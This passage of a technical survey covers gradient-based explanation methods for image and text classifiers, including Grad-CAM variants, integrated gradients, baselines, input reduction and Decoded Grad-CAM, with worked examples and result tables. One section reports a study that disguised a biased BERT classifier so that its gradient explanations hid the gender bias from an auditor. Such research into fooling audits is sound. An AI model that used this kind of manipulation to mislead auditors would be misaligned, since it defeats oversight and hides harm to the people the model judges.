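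Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM, so their results do not directly overturn the verdict on either method. They show that a failure on ordinary photographs may be partly due to the photographs. They also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods they tested passed on suitable tasks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment supports this conclusion, because Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests but still highlighted parts of the image that the network could not use.

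Recent studies use randomisation mainly to catch gross failures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the test as a complementary check and acknowledges its published shortcomings. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the weight test five times on 60 brain scans. When only the final classifying layer was scrambled, the rank correlation between old and new heat maps was 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM, but 0.92 for LayerCAM and 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, two related methods that therefore gave nearly the same pictures for a network that could no longer classify anything. When more layers were scrambled, the other methods differed from each other by less than the variation between repeats, so the test could not rank them.

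In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity scores for Grad-CAM were zero or close to it on their networks at every stage of training. That would normally be an excellent result, but they suspect a fault in how the scores handle gradient-based methods and call the scores unsuitable for evaluating Grad-CAM.

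### Small targets and better networks

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also restate the averaging flaw so that its size can be measured. They write the gradients of each map as a column with one number per cell. Grad-CAM replaces every column with a constant column, which is harmless only if the gradient is the same everywhere. In the small example, the column (3, 0, 0, −1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the squared differences add up to 9. All the squared gradients in the example add up to only 10.25, so averaging has lost most of the information in them.

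Their own method uses a singular value decomposition, a standard technique for approximating a table of numbers with a few simple patterns. It finds the single pattern over positions that best approximates the true gradients when multiplied by a different number for each map. In the example, the squared error would be about 0.22 instead of 9. They prove that Grad-CAM's error can never be smaller than their method's. HiResCAM keeps the full gradients and so has no error on this measure, which means the argument for the new method has to come from experiments.

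The experiments used 859 brain scans showing mostly small tumours, and 1,401 photographs whose objects filled 44 per cent of the image on average. In the table, lift is the share of the heat that falls inside the target, divided by the share of the image it occupies. Chance would give a lift of 1. The peak is the hottest point of the map.

| Method | Lift, scans | Peak inside tumour | Lift, photographs | Peak inside object |
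|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% |

Much of the last method's advantage in placing the peak comes from adding a second, finer layer of feature maps. The final layer for the scans had only 8 by 8 cells, and no choice of weights can make it show detail smaller than a cell. The average pituitary tumour filled 0.9 of a cell, and Grad-CAM's peak fell inside these tumours in 1.3 per cent of cases.

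Draelos and Carin's warning about overlap applies to this table too. One type of tumour has blurred edges, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be using the swelling around it, in which case a faithful map would lie partly outside the marked area. They therefore ran deletion tests on 180 images from each collection, removing pixels from hottest to coolest and averaging the probability of the label along the way. Lower scores are better, and HiResCAM's were only about 0.02 lower than Grad-CAM's on both collections (0.442 against 0.465 on the scans). Grad-CAM's averaging is flawed, but on these networks the flaw changed the deletion scores only a little.

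A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have steadier heat maps. Göller and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on subsets of ImageNet with 80 classes each and saved them at ten stages of training, which gave 90 networks with accuracies from about 10 to 80 per cent. They then made small changes to the images and measured how much Grad-CAM's maps changed. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the maps became considerably more sensitive as accuracy rose. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern design, the maps stayed fairly stable until late in training. They also measured Grad-CAM's faithfulness, as the correlation between regions' importance scores and the effect of removing those regions, and found no consistent trend with accuracy for any of the three kinds of network.

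Grad-CAM maps may also be least useful for the most serious mistakes. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM highlighted the tumour itself when an improved network recognised a cancer. But when the baseline network labelled a cancer as normal with high confidence, the maps showed no relevant activation. In such a case, the heat map would not show a radiologist where to look.

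## What a gradient means when the input is words

If a pixel's value rises from 120 to 121 on a scale from 0 to 255, the photograph still shows the same cat. The gradient of a class score with respect to that pixel therefore describes a change that could really happen. Words can't be changed in such small steps. A writer can replace "good" with "fine" or "bad", but not with a word that is 1 per cent further along. Because a vocabulary is a list of separate words, the class score has no gradient with respect to a word's place in it.

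A word's embedding consists of numbers that can change by small amounts, so researchers take the gradient with respect to those numbers. Embeddings are at the bottom of the network, before attention mixes the tokens, so each gradient still belongs to one token. But a BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so each token has 768 gradients, and somebody has to choose how to combine them into the one score a reader wants. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) list two more difficulties in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*. Many gradient methods compare the input with a neutral reference, and it is unclear what a neutral text would be. People also find it harder to check word scores by eye than to see whether a heat map falls on an object in an image.

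### Two ways to score a word

The gradient norm ignores the embedding and measures the overall size of the gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

gradient norm = square root of the sum of the squared gradients

gradient times input = sum of (gradient × embedding value)

Here is an example with embeddings of only two numbers.

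| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| film | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The gradient norm ranks "good" first, by 1.41 to 0.5, but gradient times input ranks "film" first, by 1 to 0. Both use the same network, text and gradients.

They differ because they measure different things. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove that the norm gives the largest effect a small nudge of fixed length can have on the score. Moving the embedding of "good" by 0.01 in the most effective direction changes the score by about 0.014, compared with 0.005 for "film". The norm is never negative, so it cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it.

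Gradient times input does have a sign. It estimates how much the score would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed the same. For "good", the first number in the embedding adds 2 to the score and the second subtracts 2, so the word gets a zero even though the network responds strongly to both numbers. Bastings and Filippova call what the gradient alone measures sensitivity and what gradient times input measures saliency. They point out that a model can be sensitive at some position in a text even if the word there contributed little.

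Researchers use both the norm of the gradient and gradient times input. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for explaining language models, used the norm. In preliminary tests for *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), Ding and Koehn found that the norm did much worse than gradient times input, and dropped it. *ABLE* (2026) uses gradient times input as its default for comparing language models, partly because it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network per example.

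Gradient times input takes little computation, which would be a good reason to use it if its scores closely matched the effect of removing each word. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, report that in their experiments it picked the same words for removal as an exhaustive search that tried every word. But Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, found almost no relation between gradient times input and the effect of deleting a word on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The average correlation was 0.01 on sentences from film reviews. Feng and colleagues used older and smaller networks, in which the gradient may have been a better guide to large changes. With a deeper classifier, it is safer to compare the two methods on some of your own texts before relying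 on gradient times input.

### Why a decisive word can have a gradient of zero

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is also 0. Yet x is the only reason that f is 1 instead of 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

In text, a word's gradient can easily be 0 even when the word matters. Suppose "wonderful" and "happy" each add 1 to a network's evidence of praise, and the network caps the total at 1. When both words are present, the total before the cap is 2, so a small change to either has no effect and both gradients are 0. Deleting one word also has no effect, because the other is enough to reach the cap. An explanation based on gradients or on deleting one word at a time would therefore give no credit to the only two words that mattered. Using the class score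 instead of the probability removes one cause of the problem, since probabilities level off near 0 and 1, but layers inside the network can level off too.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, and moves to the real input in a straight line. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

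integrated gradient = (input − baseline) × average gradient between baseline and input

For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so x gets full credit. In the capped example, "wonderful" and "happy" get 0.5 each. For a text, the program does this for every number in every embedding and adds up the results for each token.

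Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In practice a program takes the gradient at a limited number of points, and they found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the right total. Developers can check the total and add more points if the error is too large.

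Attributions can add up to the correct total and still give no credit to a necessary word. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. The smaller number alone determines the output at every point on the line, so integrated gradients gives all the credit to a and none to b. But setting b to 0 would also reduce the output to 0. An older method from economics averages over the orders in which a and b could be added, and gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) raises a similar problem in language models, where the straight line may run mostly through flat regions and miss the place where a token makes a difference.

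### No text is blank

Integrated gradients needs a baseline. For photographs this is usually a black image, which is a valid input that people readily accept as showing nothing. For text it has usually been an all-zero embedding, which matches no word. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that this is not a valid input, but they defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

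The choice of baseline can decide the result even in the simplest network. Suppose the score is a plain weighted sum, so that the gradient of "good" is (1, −1) everywhere. The integrated gradient is then just the gradient times the difference between the embedding (2, 2) and the baseline:

baseline (0, 0): 1 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 0

baseline (0, 2): 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 2

baseline (2, 0): 1 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2

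So "good" is irrelevant, evidence for the label, or evidence against it, depending on the baseline it is compared with, and all three answers are correct.

Two special tokens offer an alternative to plain zeros. Programs add a padding token to short texts to make them as long as the others in a batch. BERT also has a mask token, which replaced random words during training so that the network would learn to guess them. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for the mask because training never shaped the padding embedding, which may therefore lie close to some meaningful word, whereas the mask has stood in for every kind of word. The method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for the same reason. According to that paper, models trained only to continue a text from left to right have no such token, so the difficulty remains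 for most chatbots.

To avoid depending on a single baseline, other researchers average the scores over many, such as real examples from the training data, according to the review in *FRInGe* (2026). *FRInGe* itself defines the baseline as a state in which the model gives the labels probabilities that are as equal as possible. For a film review, that would mean even odds of positive and negative. This is easier to justify than a row of zeros, though the odds may be even because the evidence is balanced rather than absent.

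Zhang and colleagues don't use a blank text. They find texts that the classifier represents in a similar way and raise a word's score if similar words have large gradients there. In their example, the gradients for one computer description don't highlight the memory size, but it is highlighted once descriptions of other computers are included. This smoothing probably gives more sensible highlights. But if the classifier didn't use the memory size in this description, the smoothed explanation would hide that.

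Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask authors to report the baseline and the path along with the scores. The three values for "good" suggest that readers need at least this information.

### Does it matter that real texts lie far apart?

Harbecke argues, more fundamentally, that gradient explanations have no theoretical justification in language. Harbecke's reasoning is that a limited vocabulary and a maximum text length make the number of possible inputs finite, so every input has some space around it that contains no other text. A gradient describes what the network does in that empty space, which is meaningless because the network will never receive an input from there. Images are different, Harbecke says, because the space around an image contains other sensible images.

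Text differs from digital photographs in how much the smallest possible change can matter. Changing the brightness by one level leaves a photograph that people cannot tell from the original, while replacing "good" with another word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The finite number of inputs cannot be the whole problem, because a digital photograph stores each colour as one of 256 levels, so possible photographs also form a finite set with gaps in between.

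The network's function is also defined between the words, since a classifier will compute a score for any list of 768 numbers. The gradient at "good" is therefore a real property of that function. Training usually adjusts the embeddings themselves in small steps, so the network has been trained on vectors very close to the present one. It has been trained much less on points halfway between "good" and "bad", or halfway between "good" and a row of zeros, and little in its training determines its output there. Harbecke accepts that behaviour near a word may indicate behaviour further away if the function is smooth enough, but says that researchers have to check this first.

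The plain gradient describes the network's behavior close to a real word, but it may not predict the effect of replacing that word with any other. Integrated gradients covers the whole distance from the word to the baseline, but most of the points on that line never appeared in the network's training.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to solve this by replacing the straight path with one that stays closer to real words. Starting from the original word, their method picks one of its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and shifts that neighbour's numbers just enough for every number to keep moving steadily towards the baseline. The shifted neighbour becomes the next point on the path, and the method repeats the process from there. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average distance between the points on the path and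 the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229 for sentences from film reviews. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after removing the highest-scored words, rose from 0.248 to 0.310. Sanyal and Ren report better results than the older gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of network and dataset.

That looked like good evidence that the empty space was the cause, but Sanyal and Ren had used the padding token as their baseline. Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for DistilBERT on the same collection of sentences, and higher scores are better.

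| Method | Padding baseline (Sanyal and Ren) | Mask baseline (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, which needs no baseline | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 0.248 | 0.445 |
| Integrated gradients, path near real words | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | not tested | 0.473 |

With the mask as the baseline, the straight path did better than the bent one for all three networks and all three datasets that Enguehard tried. Changing the baseline helped far more than moving the path closer to real words. Enguehard concludes that the discrete nature of words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. The results suggest that the unfamiliar points along the path do less damage than an unsuitable starting point. They do not refute Harbecke's argument, since a method can do well on a deletion test without a theoretical basis.

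The last row is Enguehard's own method. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words away from the baseline together, so at the halfway point every word is midway between the baseline and its real value. The sequential version moves one word at a time from the mask to its real value and keeps the other words fixed. Enguehard attributes the improvement to the sentence keeping more of its meaning.

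Enguehard notes that the sequential method's scores for one word's embedding add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with that word masked. A program can compute this difference without gradients, by masking the word and running the classifier again. For a sentence of 25 words, that takes 26 runs. The sequential method with 50 points per word takes 1,250 gradient computations and produces the same ranking, apart from rounding errors. Enguehard did not include plain masking in the comparison. If the best gradient method in the table is a slow way of masking words one by one, its good score is better evidence for masking than for gradients.

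It is still unclear which gradient method is best for newer models. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language models and on models that also process images. Liu and colleagues measured gradient norms for the model's whole range of predictions instead of for a single word, and their approach beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 tests on six language models.

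### Replacing words with likely words

Harbecke's own alternative, developed with Christoph Alt, avoids the empty space by using only real words. The method hides one word, asks a language model what could stand in its place, and runs the classifier on the suggestions:

score of a word = probability with the original word − average probability with the suggested words

The average gives more weight to suggested replacements to which the language model assigns a higher probability. Unlike a deletion, a likely replacement keeps the sentence more or less intact, so mainly its information changes.

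One of Harbecke's examples is the sentence "good film, but very glum", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled positive with a probability of about 0.98. Deleting words one at a time attributed nearly all of the prediction to "good", because the probability of a positive label fell almost to zero without it. The gradient methods gave most weight to the second half of the sentence.

For each word, Harbecke drew 100 replacements from BERT. Of the replacements for "good", 34 were "good" again, which lowered the word's score. Of those for "glum", 26 were "bad", which reduced the probability of a positive label to 0.003. The word "glum" therefore counts as evidence for a positive review. This seems odd but is correct for this comparison, because a reviewer who writes "good film, but very" could easily have gone on to say something worse. Readers need to know that the score compares "glum"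 with the likely alternatives, not with leaving the word out.

The scores also help separate one label from another. A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever a word adds to one label it must take from the others, and its scores over all labels add up to zero. No word can count in favour of both positive and negative. Simple deletion scores also add up to zero when measured in probabilities, but integrated gradients scores do not in general.

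The method requires a second model and up to 100 runs of the classifier per word, though repeated suggestions reduce the number. It also gives a low score to any word that the language model can guess from the context. Harbecke defends this by arguing that such a word adds little information, but a classifier may still rely on it. For example, if the classifier relies on "Francisco", a language model given "San" will nearly always put "Francisco" back, and the word will score close to zero. The explanation then describes the information in the text more than how the classifier works.

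Harbecke points out that language models prefer grammatical sentences, so the words they suggest tend to repair mistakes, which is a problem when the classifier judges whether sentences are grammatical. On that task, the correlation between Harbecke's scores and those from simple deletion was only 0.25, against 0.52 on film-review sentences and 0.60 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The results show that the choice between removing and replacing a word can matter about as much for an explanation as it does for a deletion test, but not which method was right where the two disagreed.

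### Questions cut down to nonsense

Feng and colleagues studied the lowest-scoring words, while most work on word scores focuses on the highest-scoring ones. Their procedure, input reduction, scores each word by gradient times input, removes the word with the lowest score, and computes the scores again for the shorter text. It repeats these steps for as long as the prediction stays the same. If the scores are a good guide, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the prediction.

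One test of input reduction used a network that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. One passage says that John Jacob Astor invested $100,000 in a lighting system and that Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question down to the single word "did". The network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

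This was typical. A version of the search that tried several removals at each step cut the questions to 2.3 words on average. Feng and colleagues then gave the original and reduced questions to separate groups of online workers, whose answers scored 80.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer on the original questions and 31.7 on the reduced ones. When other workers chose between a reduced question and one cut at random to the same length, they split almost evenly. The results were similar for questions about pictures and for some judgements about whether one sentence follows from another.

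The network still had the whole passage, so "did" was not its only evidence. It may have learned to pick out whatever in a passage looks most like an answer, largely independent of the question. Feng and colleagues explain more generally that training never taught the network to be less confident when a question makes no sense, so it stays confident, and any score based on confidence has the same problem.

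In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is where the Broncos practised. Gradient times input gives "Broncos" the lowest score of any word in the question. Without that word, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the network's confidence stays at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the network rather than the explanation, since the low score correctly shows that the network made little use of the name. A reader who took the score as a sign of a bad explanation method would miss a serious fault in the network.

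The rankings were also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step of the reduction and the least important at the third, after just one supposedly unimportant word was removed. These scores came from leaving out each word in turn, so the instability is not limited to gradients. It arises because a word's importance depends on which other words are present, which a list with one score per word can't show.

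Feng and colleagues partly repaired the networks by training them further on both whole and reduced texts, rewarding correct answers on the whole texts and maximum uncertainty on the reduced ones. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed (77.4 before and 78.0 after). The reduced questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, which means the network needed more words to stay confident, though those words could still be nonsense.

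Input reduction sometimes leaves words that make sense. Wallace and colleagues included it in their toolkit and applied it to a network that marks the names of people, organisations and places. In their example, the words "in downtown" were enough for the network to mark a location. An engineer could test this sensible rule on other sentences. The method may be more useful for finding suspicious rules of this kind than for showing which words mattered in the original text.

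### Same predictions, different gradients

A function can have a steep slope even if its values barely change. For example, 0.001 × sin(1000x) stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. Adding it to another function hardly changes that function's values but can completely change its gradient.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, used this gap between values and slopes to disguise a classifier. They trained a small network to give every label the same probability while having very large gradients for a chosen part of the text, such as the first word. Then they added its outputs to those of a normal BERT classifier. The small network barely affects the choice of label but dominates the gradients. They interleaved the two networks' weights to make the pair look like a single larger BERT model.

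The combined model gave the same label as the original on 99 per cent of sentences in a film-review test and 98 per cent in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the film reviews, gradient times input gave the first word the highest score (ignoring signs) in 8.3 per cent of sentences before the change and 99.5 per cent after it. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several copies of the text with random noise, did not help, as the share still rose from 7.9 to 98.3 per cent.

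The manipulation affected integrated gradients much less. The first word got the highest score in 2.2 per cent of sentences before it and 2.8 per cent after. Integrated gradients resisted it because their scores must add up to the real change in the output. A wave has steep slopes in both directions, and they mostly cancel over the whole line. But when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients, the share on film reviews rose to 47.8 per cent.

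They were worried about a company that has to show its model to an auditor. To illustrate the danger, they trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies. They first removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the training data so that the classifier would learn to rely on gender. With the second network added, the first word of the biography got the highest gradient score in 97.4 per cent of cases. An auditor looking for words like "she" at the top of the list would have found nothing, though the biased predictions stayed nearly the same.

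The experiment used networks built to produce misleading gradients, so it doesn't show that gradients mislead in ordinary ones. But gradients can also differ a lot between ordinary networks that behave similarly. Ding and Koehn trained a 4-layer language model to imitate a 16-layer one and compared the two models' word scores. On their four datasets, the average correlation was 0.10 to 0.29 for gradient times input and 0.22 to 0.45 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.57 to 0.69, although it had failed against deliberate manipulation. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, because a shallower network can reach the same prediction in a different way.

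## Moving Grad-CAM onto text classifiers

Gradient methods for words start from the embeddings at the bottom of the network, where each list of numbers still belongs to one token. Grad-CAM works near the top, because an image network's late layers respond to features like ears and wheels instead of edges. The late layers of a text classifier should likewise respond to something closer to praise or complaint than to single words, so researchers have tried to compute word scores from those layers. This is easy in a convolutional text classifier and much harder in BERT and similar models.

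### Runs of words instead of image regions

A convolutional text classifier slides its filters along a sequence of word embeddings instead of across an image. A filter of width three covers three neighbouring words at a time. The resulting feature map is a single row of cells, each corresponding to a known run of words. Grad-CAM's formulas apply to a row in the same way as to a grid.

Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020), in *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*, applied Grad-CAM to a classifier that sorted sentences from 50 decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals into six roles, such as evidence, reasoning and citation. In one sentence that the classifier correctly labelled as evidence, the heat map was brightest on "medical records", but in one that it mislabelled, no words stood out.

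The maps were not very selective. With word2vec, an older method that gives a word the same embedding in every sentence, an average of 53 per cent of tokens scored above 15 per cent of the map's highest value. With DistilBERT embeddings, the share was 67 per cent. Górski and colleagues collected the important words from the training sentences and fed the classifier only words on that list. Its accuracy stayed at 70 per cent with word2vec and 85 per cent with DistilBERT. But the list was so long that their example sentence, "However, this evidence does not make it clear and unmistakable", lost only its last word. They didn't try a random list of the same length, so the result is weak evidence that the heat maps found the right words.

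Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, adapted Grad-CAM to a common design in which each filter passes on only its highest value in the text. Each of their 150 filters therefore picks out one run of two, three or four words:

score of a run = gradient for the filter (zero if negative) × the filter's highest value

A word's score is the sum of the scores of all the chosen runs that contain it. Suppose one filter picks "leads are wonderful" with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, and another picks "are wonderful" with a value of 1 and a gradient of 0.5. The runs score 0.6 and 0.5, so "leads" gets 0.6, while "are" and "wonderful" get 1.1 each. The method can't separate "are" from "wonderful" because both chosen runs contain the two words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni show readers whole runs instead of single words.

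Their formula also differs from Grad-CAM by scoring only the run of words that gave each filter its highest value. Only that value can affect the label in this network, but Grad-CAM uses a single weight per map, so it would put heat on every other place where the filter responded. HiResCAM avoids this error in a similar way, by keeping a separate gradient for each cell.

Online workers who saw only the top three runs of words from a product review could often name the class that the network had predicted. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), they averaged 0.65, compared with 0.12 when they saw random runs. They were much worse at using the highlights to tell a well-trained network from an undertrained one. On that task, their scores did not differ significantly from those for random highlights.

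### How self-attention mixes the words

BERT is a transformer, a network without sliding filters in which every token can draw on every other token in every layer. The mechanism for this is self-attention. From each token's list of numbers, a layer computes three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, including its own, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The layer then turns these match scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, with the same kind of formula that turns class scores into probabilities. The token's new list is a weighted sum:

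new list for a token = sum, over all tokens, of (attention weight × value list)

Suppose the text is "not good" and every list has only one number. The value is 4 for "not" and 1 for "good". The query of "good" has a match score of 1.1 with the key of "not" and 0 with its own key, which gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The new number at the position of "good" is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25.

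Suppose the score for the negative label is this number. The gradient of the score with respect to it is 1, so gradient times activation gives 3.25 to the position of "good" and 0 to the position of "not". A heat map would highlight "good" as the reason for the negative label, although 3 of the 3.25 came from "not".

BERT's basic version runs 12 of these mechanisms, called heads, side by side in each of its 12 layers. Each layer also adds a token's old list to the new one, so the token keeps part of its original information. After one layer of self-attention, every position may depend on the whole text, in proportions that change from text to text, whereas a convolutional filter of width three mixes only three neighbouring words, and anyone can look up which ones.

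In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in BERT on 408 pairs of sentences. For each position, they computed how strongly its list of numbers responds to small changes in each input embedding, then expressed each response as a share of the total. The original token at a position had a median share of 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. After the last layer, another token contributed more than the original one in 30 per cent of positions.

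But the word at a position can usually still be identified from the position's final list. Brunner and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to turn that list back into an input embedding, then looked for the nearest match among the words of the same text. This recovered the right word 93 per cent of the time. Most of what influences the list's numbers still comes from elsewhere, so a score for the position of "good" may well be about "good in this context", which is different from how much the word itself contributed.

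The same problem affects the DistilBERT heat maps of Górski and colleagues. Their convolutional filters take DistilBERT's final lists as input. The words are already mixed in those lists, so even a narrow filter could pick up information from the far end of the sentence.

The problem is most extreme in the last layer of the usual BERT classifier, which computes the label only from the final vector of a special token placed before the text. The final vectors of the actual words don't affect the label, so their gradients are zero, and gradient times activation in that layer gives the entire score to the special token, which isn't a word in the text.

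Transformers for images have similar difficulties. They cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so a program can put the scores back into a grid that looks like an ordinary heat map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to such networks. Most of the papers did not fully explain how they had adapted it, although researchers must choose among embeddings, attention weights and several intermediate results, and each choice changes what the heat map means. *TextCAM* (2025) notes that Grad-CAM's weights can also be less stable in some image transformers because of the mixing.

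### Decoding a layer back into words

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, proposed a repair for text that they call Decoded Grad-CAM. They wanted scores from the later layers because earlier studies had found that BERT's lower layers mostly carry word order, its middle layers grammar, and its final layers information about the task. Their method begins by computing a score for each position in a chosen layer:

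position score = sum, over all features, of (gradient × activation)

A feature here is one of the 768 numbers in a position's list. Grad-CAM would first average each feature's gradient over all positions, as it does over the cells of a feature map. Hou and Castanon's formula omits this average, so despite the name it is closer to HiResCAM. At the embeddings, before any mixing, it is gradient times input with negative totals set to zero.

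The next step uses a part of the network that classifiers normally discard. While BERT or RoBERTa is still learning to guess masked words, a final component called the language-model head turns each position's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon apply this head to the chosen layer and read its probabilities as estimates of how much of each token a position contains. They keep only the tokens that occur in the text and redistribute the scores:

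word score = sum, over all positions, of (probability of the word at that position × position score)

Negative totals again become zero. In an optional refinement, each position passes its score only to the few input words with the highest probabilities.

In the "not good" example, the position scores were 0 and 3.25. Suppose the head, given the second position, assigns 0.6 to "good", 0.2 to "not" and 0.2 to words outside the text. The final scores are 0.6 × 3.25 = 1.95 for "good" and 0.2 × 3.25 = 0.65 for "not". Decoding has moved some of the score to "not", but much less than the 3 out of 3.25 that "not" contributed.

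These probabilities are invented, but they show a weakness in the argument for the method. The head learned to predict the word that belongs in a position, and Brunner and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible even when most of the position's information comes from other words. A high probability for "good" therefore doesn't mean that most of the position's information comes from "good". The method also gives one score to each distinct token, so a reader cannot see which of two occurrences of "good" mattered.

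Hou and Castanon also assume that a head trained on the last layer works on the middle ones. They argue that every layer's output is roughly a weighted combination of the same features, and that fine-tuning for classification changes the network little. Experiments by Brunner and colleagues offer some support. A linear formula trained on BERT's last layer recovered words from earlier layers better than from the last one, whereas one trained on the first layer recovered less than 70 per cent of words from the last two. This suggests that using the head on earlier layers is reasonable, though their formula was not the language-model head.

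### Hiding and revealing words

To test the scores, Hou and Castanon masked the words of a text one by one, starting with the most important, and recorded how the classifier's accuracy fell. They called this the hiding game. The revealing game starts with a fully masked text and uncovers the most important words first. Each game is summarised by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of words hidden or revealed. A good method has a large area for revealing and a small one for hiding.

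The experiments used two datasets: SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. Occlusion in the table replaces a few neighbouring words at a time and measures the change in the classifier's output. Shapley values average the effect of adding each word to a blanked text, here over 25 random orders.

| Method | SST-2, revealing (higher is better) | SST-2, hiding (lower is better) | AG News, revealing (higher is better) | AG News, hiding (lower is better) |
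|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded Grad-CAM, best layer | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Same scores at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Occlusion | not tested | not tested | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| Shapley values | not tested | not tested | 0.905 | 0.567 |
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

The seventh layer worked best for SST-2 and the sixth for AG News. On SST-2, Decoded Grad-CAM wins both games easily. On AG News, Shapley values do better in both, with a large gap in the hiding game. Integrated gradients are also far ahead in that game, at 0.661 against 0.739 for Decoded Grad-CAM. Decoded Grad-CAM may still be a sensible choice when computing power is limited, because it needs only one backward pass, while Shapley values need many runs of the classifier.

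The win on SST-2 is less impressive than it looks, because Hou and Castanon ran their own method on the basic version of RoBERTa but took the other methods' scores from a software package that used the large version. They point out that the larger model is more accurate on full sentences, which should favour the other methods. But the two models can also respond differently to masked words, so the difference in areas may not be due to the explanation methods alone. Their method had no such advantage on AG News, where all the methods explained the basic version.

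Some of the competing methods also ran with weak settings. Integrated gradients on SST-2 used a baseline of zeros and only 10 points, fewer than its inventors usually needed. LIME, which scored 0.851 and 0.792 on AG News, learned from only 25 altered copies of each text, while Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave it 5,000.

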